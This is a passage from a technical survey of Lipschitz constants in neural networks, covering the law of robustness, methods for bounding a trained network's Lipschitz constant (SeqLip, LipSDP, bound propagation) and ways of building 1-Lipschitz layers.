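The bound holds up to a constant factor and some logarithmic factors. It applies to every setting of the parameters at once, so a better training method cannot avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, can improve the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

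Isoperimetry holds for many standard high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere. If d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the function differs from its average by 0.2 or more on fewer than one input in three million. The data may also be a mixture of distributions that each satisfy the condition, which suits images better because each class can be one part of the mixture.

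### Why the law holds

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are pure noise, so we set each label to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip. We fix one L-Lipschitz function f before looking at the data.

The average value of f is at least 1 away from at least one of the labels +1 and −1. Suppose it is at least 1 below +1. By isoperimetry, f reaches +1 on a random input with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n training points have the label +1, and f has to reach +1 at all of them to fit the data. Since the points are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that f fits the data is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

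A network can represent many functions, so suppose there are N candidates. The chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance for a single one, or N·exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L², so a fit requires L to be at least about √(nd/log N).

The last step is to count the candidates. A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but you can lay a fine grid over them so that every setting is close to a grid point that gives nearly the same function. The parameters must be bounded for this grid to be finite. If each of the p parameters has b grid values, then N = bᵖ and log N = p·log b. Substituting this gives √(nd/p), apart from the log b factor.

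For example, suppose the data are 60,000 points with 784 variables each, and the model has a million parameters that can each take ten values. There are then 10^1,000,000 candidate functions. With c = 1 and L = 2, the chance that a given candidate reaches +1 at all 30,000 points with that label is at most about 10^−1,268,000, so the chance that any candidate fits is at most about 10^−268,000. With L = 3, the bound for one candidate rises to about 10^−558,000. The argument no longer rules out a fit once L is above about 2.2.

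Real labels are only partly noise. Each label can be written as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g is the true function and zᵢ is the noise. Even g has a mean squared error of about σ². Expanding the square shows that a function f can have an error ε below σ² only if the average of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ is at least ε/4, which means that f partly fits the noise. A nearly constant function can hardly correlate with noise, so the same counting argument applies.

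The law would be false without noise, because the true function might be smooth and the network might represent it with few parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that an engineer can in principle avoid the law by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

### What the law gives for MNIST

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. The table gives √(nd/p), leaving out ε, the constants and the logarithms.

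| Parameters (p) | Order of the smallest L |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 |
| 1 million | 7 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

These values assume inputs with a length of about 1. A 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1 can have a length of up to 28, and multiplying the inputs by some factor divides L by that factor.

The conference version of Bubeck and Sellke's paper gives the theorem's constant explicitly, and for c = 1 it is 1/512. The proven minimum of L for a million parameters is then below 0.014, but two points with opposite labels on a sphere of radius 1 already force L to be at least 1. On MNIST, the theorem would improve on that bound only if the network had fewer than 180 parameters. The law therefore describes how L scales with the size of the network, and the values in the table are not proven limits.

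Choosing d is another problem. The pixels of a handwritten digit do not vary independently, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension". They cite estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST and use a range of 15 to 150, so a smooth fit would need between about one million and ten million parameters. In experiments Madry and colleagues published in 2018, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained MNIST networks rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million.

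This comparison is, as Bubeck and Sellke say, "highly speculative", because the experiments measured accuracy under attack on test images, in the maximum norm, while the law concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant. They used the same reasoning to suggest that robust ImageNet networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas existing networks trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion.

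### Two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2021), Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proposed that if such a network has k neurons and fits n random labels at random points on a sphere, L must be at least of order √(n/k). The later law gives the same bound, because each neuron has about d parameters, so p is about kd.

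Fitting the labels at all takes only about n/d neurons, but the conjecture implies that fitting them smoothly takes about n. That many is enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so each training point can have its own neuron, which is zero near all the others:

f(x) = sum over i of 10·yᵢ·r(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

Here r is the ReLU and xᵢ·x is the dot product. The resulting function fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of about 10, however many points there are. It is also zero almost everywhere else, so it would be worthless for prediction despite being smooth.

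The researchers also trained networks on random data and recorded the largest gradient they found. With n neurons, it stayed roughly constant as d grew, and with 10n/d neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to √d, as the conjecture predicts. Sampled gradients only give a lower bound on L, so these results support the conjecture but don't prove it.

The conjecture allows weights of any size, which Bubeck and Sellke's proof does not cover. They also showed that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves the two-layer case, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and any other piecewise linear activation.

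The idea is to count functions instead of parameter settings. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel out, and crossing a crease cannot change the slope by more than 2L, since the slope lies between −L and L on both sides. So even if an L-Lipschitz network has enormous weights, you can rewrite it with bounded weights, and the grid argument works again. The conjecture remains open in general for smooth activations, which have no creases.

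### Weaker assumptions

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) shows that the law still holds when several of its assumptions are changed. The rate remains √(nd/p) if large deviations from the average are somewhat more common than isoperimetry allows, provided n is large enough relative to p. The rate also holds when each training point depends on the previous one, as in a Markov chain. For a network with K outputs, the lower bound on L falls by a factor of √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes, unless the noise is independent of the input. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists work by Das and colleagues that extends the law from squared error to common classification losses.

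*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p) for arbitrary data. This bound lacks the factor d, so about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. For MNIST, that is 60,000 parameters instead of 47 million. The larger requirement therefore depends on how the data are distributed, and nobody has established that real images satisfy isoperimetry with a useful constant.

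The same paper gives a second lower bound, of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on p. This is the steepest-pair limit again, because as more noisy points fall in a bounded region, some with different labels end up close together. With 784 variables the effect is negligible, since 60,000^(1/784) is about 1.01.

### Size alone is not enough

The law rules out a smooth fit to noisy data for small networks, but it doesn't guarantee one for large networks. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two simplified kinds of network and measured their sensitivity, which is the norm of the gradient at a test input multiplied by the length of that input.

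In a random features model, the first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. Bombari and colleagues prove that, for many common activations, this model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), no matter how many neurons it has. They also study a neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by its linear behaviour around its starting weights. If the activation is symmetric, so that z and −z give the same value, the kernel model's sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), which matches the law.

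The random features result assumes that n is small compared with d^1.5, which is about 22,000 for MNIST. But the researchers saw similar behaviour on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, where models with tanh activation were much more sensitive than models with the symmetric activation z².

### Dividing the scores by L

Requiring a small Lipschitz constant should not make a classifier's predictions worse, because its scores can be rescaled. If a trained classifier has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a classifier with Lipschitz constant 1. The highest score is still the highest, so every prediction stays the same, and so does the distance from each input to the nearest change of class.

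Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022), use this argument to show that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent decision boundaries as complicated as those of any other network. They trained one on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on the training set. Such networks therefore lose accuracy in practice because of how people train them and because people require large certified radii.

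This does not contradict the law, even though random labels are pure noise and the network fitted nearly all of them with L = 1. The law applies to matching the numerical values of the labels, while a classifier only has to put the scores in the right order.

Suppose a network with one output fits the labels +1 and −1 exactly with L = 7. Dividing its output by 7 gives L = 1 and outputs of about +0.14 and −0.14. Every sign is still correct, but the mean squared error rises from 0 to (1 − 1/7)², or about 0.73. The noise level for coin-flip labels is 1, so ε, the gap between the noise level and the error, falls from 1 to 0.27. For a million parameters, this lowers the law's minimum L from about 7 to about 1.9, which is consistent with L = 1 given that the law omits constants.

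Dividing a classifier's outputs by a constant lowers L but doesn't increase the certified radius, because the margin shrinks by the same factor. The radius depends on the ratio of L to the margin, which the law limits for networks that fit noisy labels. Regression outputs can't be rescaled this way, because dividing a correct prediction of 20 degrees by 7 would make it wrong.

The certified radius may be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest change of class, so a limit on the radius does not imply the same limit on the distance. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) bounds the true distance. In Peter's summary, the result applies to a classifier that fits n samples exactly and comes from a finite set whose size has logarithm p, with p at least n. Its average distance to the boundary is then at most of order p/(n√d), so keeping that distance constant as the data grow requires p to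 be at least of order n√d. For MNIST this is about 1.7 million, again ignoring constants, compared with 47 million for a smooth fit to the label values.

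## Computing a Lipschitz bound for a trained network

For a trained network, slopes measured at individual inputs give lower limits on the Lipschitz constant L, and calculations on the weights give upper limits. Only an upper limit can support a guarantee, but the gap between the two shows the most that the upper limit could be lowered.

### Searching for the steepest slope

Software that computes gradients for training can also compute the Jacobian at any input, and the spectral norm of the Jacobian is the slope there. Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured these slopes in networks trained without any attempt to make them smooth. Their lower bound on L is the largest slope among the training inputs they checked, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds.

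In the first two networks tested, both small ReLU networks, the lower and upper limits on L grew during training. With 256 neurons per hidden layer, the lower limit grew 63-fold and the upper limit 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons per layer, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold. L clearly changes during training even in the wider network, although some theories treat very wide networks as barely changing.

In deep networks the two limits are much further apart. For a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the upper limit after training was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope in a sample of 200,000 images. The upper limit was already around 10²⁷ before training. Even the lower limit is hard to compute at this size. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for each of the 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation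 as training the network again.

Khromov and Singh argue that the true constant is close to the lower limit. In a two-dimensional test problem with three classes, the steepest slope at a training point was 135.8. The steepest slope among a million points spread over the whole input region was 144.2, while the upper limit was 389.1. The slope was steepest along the boundaries between classes, and some training points were close to those boundaries. For a ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images where the network's slope was steepest and blended them into a million mixtures, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two.

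The two-dimensional result is convincing because a million points leave gaps only about 0.01 wide in a square with sides of 10. A million mixtures of photographs cover almost none of the space of images, so they could easily miss a narrow spike. L for a large classifier is plausibly far below the product bound, but sampling cannot prove it.

### How slopes change with network size and label noise

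As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the width at which the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) found that slopes follow the same pattern. The researchers trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels randomised, and computed the root-mean-square slope over the training images. This slope peaked near the same width as the test error and then fell, as did the product bound. The measured slope also followed this pattern in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier.

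The fall is consistent with the law of robustness, under which larger networks can fit the data more smoothly but are not guaranteed to. These measurements show that ordinary training does produce smoother fits in larger networks.

Gamba and colleagues connect this to the network's sensitivity to its weights. The first layer multiplies the weight matrix W₁ by the input x, so a small change in either one reaches the rest of the network in the same way. It follows that

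slope with respect to x ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · slope with respect to W₁

If a network's output changes little when W₁ changes, it therefore also changes little when the input changes, unless ‖W₁‖ is large. They also found that the training loss, as a function of the weights, curves most sharply at the width where the slopes peak.

A network can have a small slope and still be useless. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled. As more labels were shuffled, the steepest slope first rose, because the networks had to bend more to fit the wrong labels, and then fell. Their explanation for the fall is that a network too small to memorise random labels does best by giving nearly the same output for every input, which makes L small.

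### Estimating slopes where nobody has sampled

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each one. The gradient at a training point gives the slope throughout that point's region, but most regions contain no training point. In *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021) looked for information about these empty regions in the record of the training run.

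The first layer adds a bias vector to W₁x, so changing the bias has the same effect as changing W₁x by the same amount. The network's slope at x is therefore at most ‖W₁‖ times its slope with respect to the bias. The slope with respect to the bias can be computed from a training step, because each step moves the bias by that slope times the learning rate and the derivative of the loss. Suppose the bias moves by 0.002 when the learning rate is 0.01 and the derivative is 0.1. The slope with respect to the bias is then 0.002/(0.01 × 0.1) = 2. If ‖W₁‖ = 3, the network's slope at that training point is at most 6.

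Loukas and colleagues also show that slopes in empty regions are linked to slopes in regions with data. If the bias moves slowly and steadily late in training, the slope is bounded even in some regions far from any training point. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, gives more information about the function and a tighter estimate of the global Lipschitz constant. These results are useful evidence about a training method, but some hold only with high probability, and someone who has only the finished weights cannot apply them.

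CLEVER (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates the largest gradient near an input by sampling gradients at random points around it and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a robustness score.

The score is only an estimate, not a certified radius. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the method scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound on L. Underestimating L always makes a network look safer than it is. If the random samples all miss the spike in the first section's one-dimensional example, for instance, every sampled gradient is zero. No statistical method can recover the spike from those zeros, so the estimated safe distance would be unlimited.

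### Multiplying the layers' constants

The layer-by-layer product from the first section is the upper bound that takes the least computation. The power method estimates the spectral norm of each matrix by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a strict certificate has to allow for the remaining error.

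*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) introduces AutoLip, which extends the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants to networks with branches. AutoLip multiplies the constants along each path and adds the products where paths join. It works for any network built from operations whose slopes have known bounds.

The product can be very loose, even for a simple function. The absolute value of x needs only two ReLUs:

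|x| = r(x) + r(−x)

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer's matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, but the slope of |x| is never more than 1 in size. A slope of 2 would require both ReLUs to change the output in the same direction at once, but one is always off when the other is on.

If we chain 20 copies of this network, feeding each one's output into the next, the result is still |x|, because taking the absolute value again changes nothing. L is therefore still 1, but the product bound is 2²⁰, or about a million.

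Scaman and Virmaux found the same growth in trained networks. Their networks had two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough that they could find the steepest slope quite accurately by testing a fine grid of points.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

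The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is about 5 times too large for a network with four layers and over 1,100 times too large for one with ten. The SeqLip method reduces this error considerably.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron is on or off at almost every input. The Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Finding L means finding the on-off pattern that gives this matrix the largest spectral norm. A hundred neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check.

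Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They show how to choose the weights so that the squared norm equals any given function from a family of quadratic functions of the pattern, and maximising those functions is known to be NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can compute L exactly for every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

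The theorem concerns exact answers for every possible network, so it does not rule out good bounds on particular ones. Exact methods work on tiny networks. One of them, LipMIP, uses integer programming, a standard technique for searching through yes-or-no choices. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that LipMIP took 16 seconds to find a local constant for a network with 32 neurons per hidden layer. With 64 neurons per layer, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound by then was 102.6, worse than the product bound of 33.0.

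### SeqLip: checking whether the stretches line up

Each matrix stretches one direction more than any other. The product bound is exact only if the first layer maps its most-stretched direction onto the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through the network. ReLUs can improve this alignment by setting some coordinates to zero, but they cannot rotate a vector freely.

In the |x| network, the first layer turns every change in x into a multiple of (1, −1). The second layer stretches (1, 1) most and sends (1, −1) to zero. When one ReLU is off, the change that reaches the second layer is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), which lies halfway between the direction that layer stretches most and the one it sends to zero.

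For each pair of neighbouring layers, SeqLip finds the largest stretch they can produce together over all on-off patterns of the ReLUs between them, then multiplies the results. Most matrices belong to two pairs, so the method splits each one's stretch between its pairs by taking square roots. For |x|, the joint stretch is the largest value of |σ₁ − σ₂|, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs and lie between 0 and 1. That value is 1, which is correct, and SeqLip also gives 1 for the 20 stacked copies.

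Scaman and Virmaux calculate how much SeqLip can lower the bound in an ideal case, where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Each layer of ReLUs then reduces the bound by a factor of π, so the bound for a network with five linear layers falls by a factor of about 97. The reduction was smaller for trained networks. SeqLip lowered the bound from 4.5 million to 820,000 for a ten-layer MNIST classifier and from 36.2 million to 5.45 million for AlexNet. The steepest slope that a search found for the MNIST classifier was 108.

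These last two results are not proven bounds. SeqLip can check every pattern only when a layer has at most about 20 neurons. For larger layers, a "greedy" version searches for the worst pattern, and if it misses that pattern, its result is too low. In the ten-layer network from the table, the greedy value was 2,463.36, slightly below the exact value of 2,463.44. The AlexNet calculation also used only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, which measure how much the layer stretches its input along its main directions.

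### LipSDP: one proof for the whole network

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, replaces each ReLU with a fact about it: between any two inputs, its average slope lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by u and its output by v, this fact is equivalent to

v(u − v) ≥ 0

LipSDP combines these inequalities for all the neurons into a proof that the output cannot change too much. The |x| network is small enough to do this by hand. Let x change by Δ. The inputs of the two ReLUs change by Δ and −Δ, and their outputs change by some amounts a and b. So a(Δ − a) ≥ 0 and b(−Δ − b) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by a + b, and multiplying out the brackets confirms that

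(a + b)² = Δ² − (Δ − a + b)² − 2·a(Δ − a) − 2·b(−Δ − b)

The three terms subtracted from Δ² are all nonnegative, so |a + b| ≤ |Δ|, which proves that L is at most 1.

Choosing the multipliers, which are both 2 here, is the difficult part. LipSDP finds them with semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that can handle the constraint that a quadratic expression is never positive. Standard software can find the best multipliers, given enough time and memory. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

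Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a variant called LipSDP-Network, which they call the most accurate. It adds a constraint for every pair of neurons, but this constraint is not valid for ReLUs. It requires the output changes of two neurons to differ by no more than their input changes. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, but the first neuron's output rises by 1 while the second's stays at 0. This variant therefore doesn't give a proven bound. The other two variants don't have this problem.

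On MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Its main limitation is computing time. On a nine-core processor, a network with a single hidden layer took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. The largest network had 50,000 neurons, in 500 hidden layers of 100 each, and also took about 12 minutes. Handling it required splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

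Later work reduced the computation LipSDP needs. In a network that is a chain of layers, each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most entries of the matrix in LipSDP's main constraint are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to replace the constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. The advantage over the original method grows with depth.

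### Bounding the slope around one input

Hein and Andriushchenko left tight local bounds for deep networks as an open problem. Shi and colleagues address it with bound propagation, which follows ranges of possible values through the network. They use the maximum norm, so the region around an input contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. The method has three steps:

1. Go forward through the network and find a range for the input of every neuron. A ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the region has slope 1, and one whose input stays negative has slope 0. The slope of any other ReLU may be anything from 0 to 1.
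2. Go backward through the chain rule from the output and find a range for every entry of the Jacobian.
3. Add up the largest possible sizes of the entries in each row. The largest total is the bound.

Most of the looseness comes from the undecided neurons in step 2. Suppose a slope J from later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and passes through an undecided ReLU. An earlier method, RecurJac, uses an upper limit of 1.5 for the result, whatever the value of J. Shi and colleagues use the line 0.5J + 0.75, which is also a valid upper limit but falls to 0.75 when J is 0 and to 0 when J is −1.5. They prove that no straight line gives a tighter upper limit.

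The table shows the average bounds for the first 100 test images in each collection. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac's limits | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
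| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87.1 million | 714,000 | 25,096 | 137 s |

With more computing time, the method can tighten the bounds further by picking an undecided neuron, bounding the "on" and "off" cases separately and keeping the larger bound. About a minute of this lowered the bound for the smallest MNIST network from 688 to 397. It made almost no difference for the convolutional MNIST network.

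The bound on TinyImageNet improves by a factor of about 3,500 but is still too large to be useful. In the maximum norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. With a margin of 10, the radius is 10/(2 × 25,096), or about 0.0002, a twentieth of one brightness step.

If the range for an entry of the Jacobian is entirely positive, it also proves that the output rises with the corresponding input. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict people's income level. For 98 of 100 people, they proved that its score for "high income" rises with weekly working hours over the whole range in the data. They could prove the same for age for only 40 people.

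### What recent work has added

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that part of the product's looseness is easy to remove. If you divide the weights going into a ReLU by 10 and multiply the weights coming out of it by 10, the network computes the same function, but the product may change.

Suppose a network has two separate channels. One multiplies its input by 1 before the ReLU and by 100 after it, and the other multiplies by 100 before and by 1 after. Each layer has spectral norm 100, so the product of the norms is 10,000. Rescaling both channels to multiply by 10 before the ReLU and 10 after it reduces the product to 100, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant.

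A search for the best rescaling of a three-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a faster relative of LipSDP from 2024, reached a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling gave more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

The same paper explains why LipSDP and related methods can stay loose no matter how long they run. These methods use the weights but not the biases, which determine where each ReLU switches on. For example, suppose 100 ReLUs all receive x with weight 1, and half add to the output with weight 1 and half with weight −1. If they all switch on at the same x, they cancel and L is 0. If positive and negative ones switch on alternately, L is 1. If all the positive ones switch on at x = 0 and all the negative ones at x = 1, the slope between these points is 50. The weights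 are the same in all three cases, so a method that ignores the biases cannot give a bound below 50 for any of them.

This weakens one of the claims for LipSDP. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that their bounds on MNIST networks almost match the true constants, because the bounds are close to the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices. That norm is the network's slope when every neuron is on. But there may be no input that switches every neuron on, in which case the true constant can be lower. The match does show that LipSDP comes close to the best bound that can be computed without the biases.

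Local methods do use the biases, but Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative over large regions. In a small enough region around a typical input, no neuron switches and the Jacobian at the centre gives the exact constant. As the region grows, more neurons may switch and the ranges widen. Other recent methods gain accuracy, but their running time can grow exponentially. According to the review by Kuang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2025) split the problem into cases, and Biertümpfel and colleagues (2026) combine case splitting with semidefinite programming to reduce some of these weaknesses.

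Correcting the constants of individual layers can also tighten the bound. Luo and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, is 1/4, not the 1 that Scaman and Virmaux had used. A bound that uses 1 is still valid, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers it is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times larger than one that uses 1/4. Luo and colleagues also give 1/2 instead of 1 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

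The table compares the methods by the largest networks in these experiments.

| Method | Guarantee | Reported cost | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest sampled slope | Lower limit only | One Jacobian per input | ResNet-50 and a vision transformer |
| CLEVER | None | One gradient per sampled point | Not compared here |
| Product of layer constants | Global upper bound | One norm per layer | ResNet-50 |
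| Product after rescaling | Global upper bound | 31 seconds | 3 layers, 100 neurons wide |
| SeqLip, all patterns | Global upper bound | Up to 2²⁰ patterns per layer | 10 layers of 20 neurons |
| SeqLip, greedy | None, may be too low | A search at each layer | AlexNet |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Global upper bound | 12 minutes | 50,000 hidden neurons, in five-layer pieces |
| Bound propagation | Upper bound near one input | 137 seconds per image | 6-layer convolutional network |
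| LipMIP | Exact near one input | 16 seconds | 32 neurons per hidden layer |

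## Building a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance

An engineer can build a network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, whatever values the parameters take during training, by giving every layer a constant of at most 1. The network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is also at most 1, however deep the network is.

The ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz, and adding the same bias to two vectors doesn't change the difference between them, so it is enough to keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix at or below 1. The same method works for any other constant K > 0, because multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by K gives a K-Lipschitz network.

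### Why orthogonal matrices keep the bound tight

A bound of 1 can still be loose. If one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, each matrix has spectral norm 1, but together they multiply both inputs by 0.1. The true constant is therefore 0.1, and the certified radius is a tenth of what it would be if computed from that constant. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant would be 10⁻¹⁰, while the bound would still be 1.

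Orthogonal matrices avoid the looseness of product bounds, which arises because the direction one layer stretches most rarely matches the direction the next layer stretches most. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. It then rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so it stretches no direction more than another and this mismatch cannot occur. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so without activations the bound of 1 would be exact.

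Brau and colleagues group the ways of imposing the constraint by whether they act in the loss, in a formula that produces the weights, or in the optimiser, which updates the weights during training.

### A penalty in the loss

Cisse and colleagues took the first approach in 2017 with Parseval networks. For every weight matrix W, they add this term to the loss:

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

The norm in this formula is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the penalty is zero only when WᵀW = I.

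If β and the step size are both 1/2, a gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each singular value s, the stretch along one of the matrix's main directions, becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. Mathematicians have used this procedure since 1971 to find the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one.

Training, however, has to balance the penalty against the loss on the data, and engineers can run only a few such steps after each update. The matrices therefore end up close to orthogonal but not exactly orthogonal. If each of 50 layers has a spectral norm of 1.01, the product of the norms is 1.64. The engineer can still measure the norms after training and use their product as the bound, but the constant is no longer known in advance.

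### A map from free parameters to weights

The second approach trains a matrix θ, which can take any value, and uses a fixed formula to turn θ into a weight matrix W with spectral norm at most 1. Ordinary gradient descent works because the gradient passes through the formula as it does through any other part of the network. After training, the engineer can compute W once and store it.

The table applies three such formulas to the matrix θ with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), whose spectral norm is 2.41.

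| Method | Formula for W | Rows of W | Largest and smallest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | (0.41, 0.83) and (0, 0.41) | 1 and 0.17 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ | (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 1 and 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢ = sum over j of \|θᵀθ\|ᵢⱼ | (0.58, 0.76) and (0, 0.38) | 1 and 0.22 |

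Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the simplest method. It divides the whole weight matrix by its spectral norm, which is estimated with the power method. This sets the largest stretch to 1 but doesn't change the ratios between the stretches. In the example, the smallest is still about a sixth of the largest, so the bound can still get looser with each layer, as described above.

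The Cayley transform turns any skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. In the example, A has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and it is skew-symmetric because transposing it only changes its sign. For any such matrix, Ax is at right angles to x, so x + Ax and x − Ax have the same length by Pythagoras. The transform sends x + Ax to x − Ax, so it preserves length. The result in the table is a rotation by about 127 degrees. Training requires a matrix inverse for every layer at every step.

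AOL, from Prach and Lampert (2022), rescales the columns of θ without computing an inverse or a spectral norm. It divides column i by √Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. In the example, θᵀθ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), so AOL divides the columns of θ by √3 and √7. For any vector v, the squared length of θv is the sum of (θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ·vᵢ·vⱼ over all i and j. Since |vᵢ·vⱼ| is never more than (vᵢ² + vⱼ²)/2, and θᵀθ is symmetric, the squared length is at most the sum of Dᵢ·vᵢ². After the columns are divided, this bound becomes the sum of vᵢ², which is the squared length of v, so the spectral norm of the rescaled matrix is always at most 1.

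If the columns of θ are at right angles to each other, θᵀθ is diagonal and AOL gives an exactly orthogonal matrix. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that AOL layers tend to become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

### Why convolutions are harder

Most image classifiers use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel), a 3-by-3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights, but the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

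Constraining the kernel as if it were an ordinary matrix does not constrain the convolution in the same way. For example, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has length 1. Applied to a row of pixels, it outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair divided by √2. If all the pixels are equal, every output is √2 times the pixel value, so the Lipschitz constant is at least √2. If the pixels alternate between 1 and −1, every output is zero.

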